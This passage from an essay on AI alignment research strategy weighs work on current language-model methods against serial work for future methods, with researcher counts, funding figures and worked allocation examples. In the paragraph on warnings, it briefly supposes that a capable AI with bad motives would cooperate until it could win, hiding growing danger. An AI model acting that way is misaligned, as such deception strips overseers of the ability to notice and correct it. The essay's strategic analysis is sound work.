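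One reader of Soares's note objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up enormously when a country assigns many people to it, as in wartime. Another replied that engineers can divide a problem once somebody knows what solving it would involve, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. There is also no reliable way to tell in advance which research is serial, so work that only looks deep and slow could be protected for decades when it shouldn't be.

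Soares also thinks alignment researchers don't "stack", because each talented newcomer tends to start a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. A commenter replied that more directions still mean more chances that one will succeed. That is a good reason to fund several serial projects, but it doesn't shorten the minimum time each one needs.

AI could shorten that minimum. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that useful research effort is limited by either the effort available or the means of dividing it and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. Teams of AI agents improve those means. An agent that thinks faster than a person might also finish a strictly sequential argument sooner. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that Resolution, a new alignment laboratory, believes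 the leading systems can already contribute meaningfully to alignment theory.

If Resolution is right, some theoretical work can wait for better AI assistants. But the assistants have to be trustworthy, and their help has to come before the new method does. Their help also does little for steps that depend on slow measurements. For example, one approach Byrnes has considered for brain-like AGI might require a map of a human brain's wiring, which he thinks is probably decades away.

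Soares wrote his note mainly to warn researchers against alignment work that also makes AI more capable, because such work leaves less time for serial work. The earlier calculations left out this drawback of working on current methods. If such work brought every date forward by a year, a ten-year project for a new method would lose about a twentieth of its chance of being ready. One person's contribution to that is tiny, but preference learning, which made language models far more useful, shows that an alignment technique can have a large effect of this kind. A reader asked how Soares would judge methods for supervising stronger AI, which often make that AI more capable when they work.

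### What people would learn by waiting

Ord's argument for delay assumes that the danger becomes clearer as it approaches, but Byrnes expects a new method to stay unclear almost until it arrives. As an example, Byrnes says that George's algorithms probably hold the record on a benchmark or two, yet hardly anyone outside a small circle follows his progress. Someone who waited until 2032 for a clearer view of such a method might learn very little.

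Suppose that in half the later cases a new method develops in public, and waiting five years makes a project twice as good. In the other half, we learn nothing by waiting. The average improvement is then 50 percent, which justifies delaying a ten-year project but not a twenty-year one. The urgency reply is therefore right about much of the work for late cases, but wrong about the longest projects and methods that arrive without warning.

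Byrnes also doubts that people would use a warning well. He recalls that in early 2020 commentators compared COVID deaths so far with flu deaths, while COVID deaths were growing exponentially, and that the US government stopped scientists from testing people for the virus. Some of the companies best placed to notice a danger from AI would be making money from the technology. A capable AI with bad motives would also have reason to cooperate until it could win, so the danger could grow without any visible increase in trouble.

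Byrnes admits that he picked his examples to prove a point. Funders, at least, can react quickly to a danger they see. According to NeuronFeed, Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, decided on its grant to Resolution in six weeks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. But Coefficient Giving was reacting to systems that everybody can see.

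Byrnes's remedy concerns the order of discoveries more than their dates. He wants people to learn how to give a brain-like AI good motives before anyone learns exactly how the cortex learns. If the learning algorithm came first, anybody with suitable chips could build a powerful AI that nobody knew how to align, and people would have good commercial reasons to run it anyway. So he asks neuroscientists like George to study the brain's innate drives first and return to the cortex later. Putting off work on motives until the algorithm is known would reverse the order he wants, even if the algorithm is twenty years away.

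### How the field divides its effort now

By a rough estimate, between 9 and 67 of the 620 people in the 2025 count of technical AI safety work on something that doesn't depend on current methods. The lower figure (1.5 percent) includes only agent foundations and brain-like AGI. The higher figure (11 percent) adds everyone in reinforcement learning safety, value learning, theory, provably safe AI, interdisciplinary research and groups of AIs. It is too high, since many of those people study deep learning too.

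A count of publications gives a similar result. Of the 2,328 AI safety papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, only 27, or 1.2 percent, were about agent foundations. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the 2026 figures cover only two of the conferences. Much abstract theory appears in blog posts instead, so these conferences are a poor place to look for it.

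We can also use the papers to check the carry-over estimate. About 30 percent were about interpretability or monitoring, and 7 percent about supervising AIs that are hard for people to judge. The same guesses as before for each kind of research give an average carry-over of 0.11, very close to the break-even point of about 0.12.

Arb Research estimates that most theoretical research programmes have between one and ten people. Members of one such programme start from something like the critics' premise, expecting that later AI will run on different computational machinery and that tools for reading and steering today's networks won't transfer. They are looking for a way to describe a system's goals that doesn't depend on what the system is made of.

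Funding is harder to break down by approach. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) sorts it by funder, listing thirteen whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. Some of this money is counted twice, and some may go to other catastrophic risks. Grants vary widely in size. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AIs that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round and has paid another $75,000 in prizes.

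The large grant may still help with a new method, because Resolution's head, Geoffrey Irving, has worked on debate and on proofs that an oversight scheme would succeed given enough resources. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Some of them may well prefer problems that don't depend on the details of language models.

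The best-known long-term effort on other approaches was MIRI's. According to *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics in 2013. Its researchers studied decision theory and logical induction, which concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They hoped to understand an idealised agent before anyone built a real one. As large neural networks became dominant, donors lost interest in theory that ignored them. MIRI changed direction in 2018 and again in 2024, when it gave up technical research for communications and policy. The 2025 count lists ten technical researchers at MIRI before the 2024 change, more than the nine who remain in agent foundations and brain-like AGI combined.

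According to the genealogy, the programme ended because its main host organisation changed its mission, with the problem still unsolved. Eleven years of work without a solution is some evidence for Ord's warning about starting too early. It is weaker evidence against Soares, whose hypothetical chains of serial work take 25 years. The programme's end also shows that funders of serial work shouldn't rely on one organisation to carry it through.

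The decline of work on foundations and strategy is partly a decline in its share of the field. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, it accounts for 67 percent of recorded events between 2005 and 2013 but only 6 percent between 2024 and 2026. The earlier period contains just nine events, so the work's share fell mainly because the rest of the field grew.

### From estimates to a decision

A person or funder can turn the earlier estimates into a decision in seven steps.

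1. Give a probability to each of the four combinations of method and date, and leave something for neither method succeeding.
2. Estimate how much work people will have done in each case by the time they need the answer, including any who would change subject late.
3. Estimate the relevance of the particular project.
4. Estimate carry-over twice, once for the project and once for everybody else's work.
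5. Ask how many years the project needs and what people would learn by postponing it. Start early if the chain is long and waiting would teach little.
6. Multiply by what this person, or the people this grant would support, could actually achieve.
7. Compare the next year of work or the next grant across the options, then repeat the calculation when other people have moved.

The seventh step prevents the common mistake of treating a shortage in the field as a reason for everyone to fill it. Suppose somebody decides that 10 percent of the 620 people should work on approaches independent of current methods. On the strict count, nine do, so the field is 53 short. That is a reason for the next suitable person to join them, but not for every reader of the calculation to do so, since 200 recruits would far exceed the target. It also doesn't follow that an excellent interpretability researcher should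 become a mediocre theorist.

### A researcher who knows language models

Suppose a researcher has studied the internals of language models for five years. She could continue that work, switch to methods for supervising more capable AIs, or switch to a new method. She thinks that for the next few years she would be 80 percent as productive as she is now if she worked on supervision, and 30 percent as productive if she worked on a new method, because she would have to learn a lot of neuroscience or mathematics.

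The table multiplies her productivity by the value of an hour from the running example. It uses the earlier carry-over figures for her own work (0.05 for internals, 0.5 for oversight) and two averages for everyone else's.

| Her choice | Productivity | Value if others' carry-over averages 0.125 | Value if it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals of language models | 1.0 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| Oversight | 0.8 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
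| A new method | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.032 |

Oversight is the best option in both columns, though only narrowly in the first. She should stay with internals if moving would reduce her productivity by more than about a third. She might also have an unusually good idea about internals, which would matter more than the difference between 0.033 and 0.038.

Moving to a new method would make sense only if she kept much more of her skill. If nothing carried over from others, she would need to be at least 63 percent as productive there as she is now. If the average carry-over were 0.125, she would need to be more productive there than she is now.

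So the urgency reply is roughly the right advice for her, because her skills are most useful in the early cases and she can reconsider later. Forethought reached a similar conclusion about experienced researchers. But she can do better than just carrying on if she chooses problems that would remain if language models disappeared.

A student with the same beliefs should choose differently. Suppose he won't be ready to do useful research until 2032, so he can help only in the later cases, not the "soon" ones. With an average carry-over of 0.125, his time would be worth 0.001 per unit on current methods, about 0.004 on oversight and about 0.006 on a new method. These figures should guide only his choice between subjects, and don't mean his career is worth a tenth of hers. Delaney similarly suggests that people at AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and school pupils on longer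 ones, even if they agree about the probabilities.

### A funder with ten years

A funder has more freedom than a researcher because it can hire people with whatever skills a project needs. It can also promise to pay them for ten years, which few employers do. Suppose it has $100 million to spend between 2027 and 2036 and accepts the original four-cell probabilities and an average carry-over of 0.125. A typical hour of work is then worth 0.035 on current methods and 0.034 on a new method. These values are so close that the funder should choose between them by which work needs to start early.

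One reasonable division would be this.

| Purpose | Amount | When to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial research for a new method | $25 million | Evenly over ten years |
| Training and new institutions | $15 million | Mostly in the first five years |
| Oversight and other work likely to carry over | $40 million | Mostly before 2032 |
| Reserve | $20 million | When the evidence changes |

If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, the first item pays for ten people for the whole decade, which would roughly double the number now working on agent foundations and brain-like AGI. With logarithmic returns, a second group of ten would add a little more than half as much as the first, so the case for this item weakens quickly as it grows. The funder should spread the money across several projects and organisations and require write-ups of failed approaches, in case an institution changes course as MIRI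 did.

Funders who give ten-year support could still review the work every two or three years, asking whether the researchers have ruled anything out or found a clearer way to state the problem. They shouldn't ask whether the researchers have improved a score on today's models, because that would push the researchers back towards the work they were hired to avoid.

The funding for training is based on Ord's argument that growth is worth more when it starts early. The training should teach people enough about learning algorithms that they can change research topics, since a course on how one company's chatbots behave would soon be out of date. There seem to be candidates, as the Corrigibility Research Fund turned away more than 90 applicants in its first round, though nobody outside the fund can say how many deserved support.

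The largest item goes to current methods because they account for six sevenths of the early cases. But the funder should check what its money adds. Its whole budget is smaller than Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution, and a larger donor might pay for any good oversight project the funder turned down. If so, the funder should move some of the $40 million to work that larger donors tend to overlook.

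The reserve is the part most at risk. Under the original probabilities, there is a 35 percent chance that transformative AI arrives before the end of 2031, and any money still in the bank would then have gone unused. With the shorter timelines that many forecasters adopted in 2026, the chance is 70 percent, and a reserve of $5 million would be more sensible. Someone with those timelines would also cut the training budget, since few of the students would finish in time.

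### Evidence that should change the split

Researchers and funders should write down in advance what would change their minds. A large change in the evidence should move a lot of effort. Suppose current methods stall for two years although developers keep adding computing power, and that such a stall is six times as likely if current methods aren't going to succeed soon (60 percent against 10 percent). The probability of "current methods, soon" then falls from 0.30 to 0.07. With an average carry-over of 0.125, the value of an hour on a new method goes from about equal to that of a typical hour on current methods to more than three times as much. (This ignores the two years that pass while people watch.)

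Several kinds of evidence deserve a place on the list.

- Abilities stop improving despite more computing. One measure isn't enough, as the long stall in OpenAI's pretraining loss showed. A convincing stall would also appear in long practical tasks and would survive attempts to fix the training process.
- A rival method improves faster at equal cost. Its present score matters less than its rate of improvement. If a rival halves its errors with every tenfold increase in computing while language models cut theirs by 30 percent, a rival that starts with four times as many errors will be ahead after five such increases. Researchers can test the first two or three cheaply.
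- AI systems propose new learning algorithms that work. An algorithm that learns in some way deep learning can't, and keeps its advantage when other people run it on a larger scale, should raise the probability of a new method arriving soon. It should also move people towards checking the AI researchers that found it.
- A safety technique succeeds or fails on an unfamiliar design. If oversight methods keep working on systems that share little with language models, carry-over is higher than the critics think, and there is less need for separate work on a new method. Repeated failure would point the other way.
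- Serial work turns out to be quick. If AI agents finish in months a piece of alignment theory that experts expected to take ten years, and experts can verify the result, much more of the theory can wait.
- The neglected subjects stop being neglected. Fifty new people working on brain-like AGI would remove most of the premium on joining them, even if nobody's forecast had changed.
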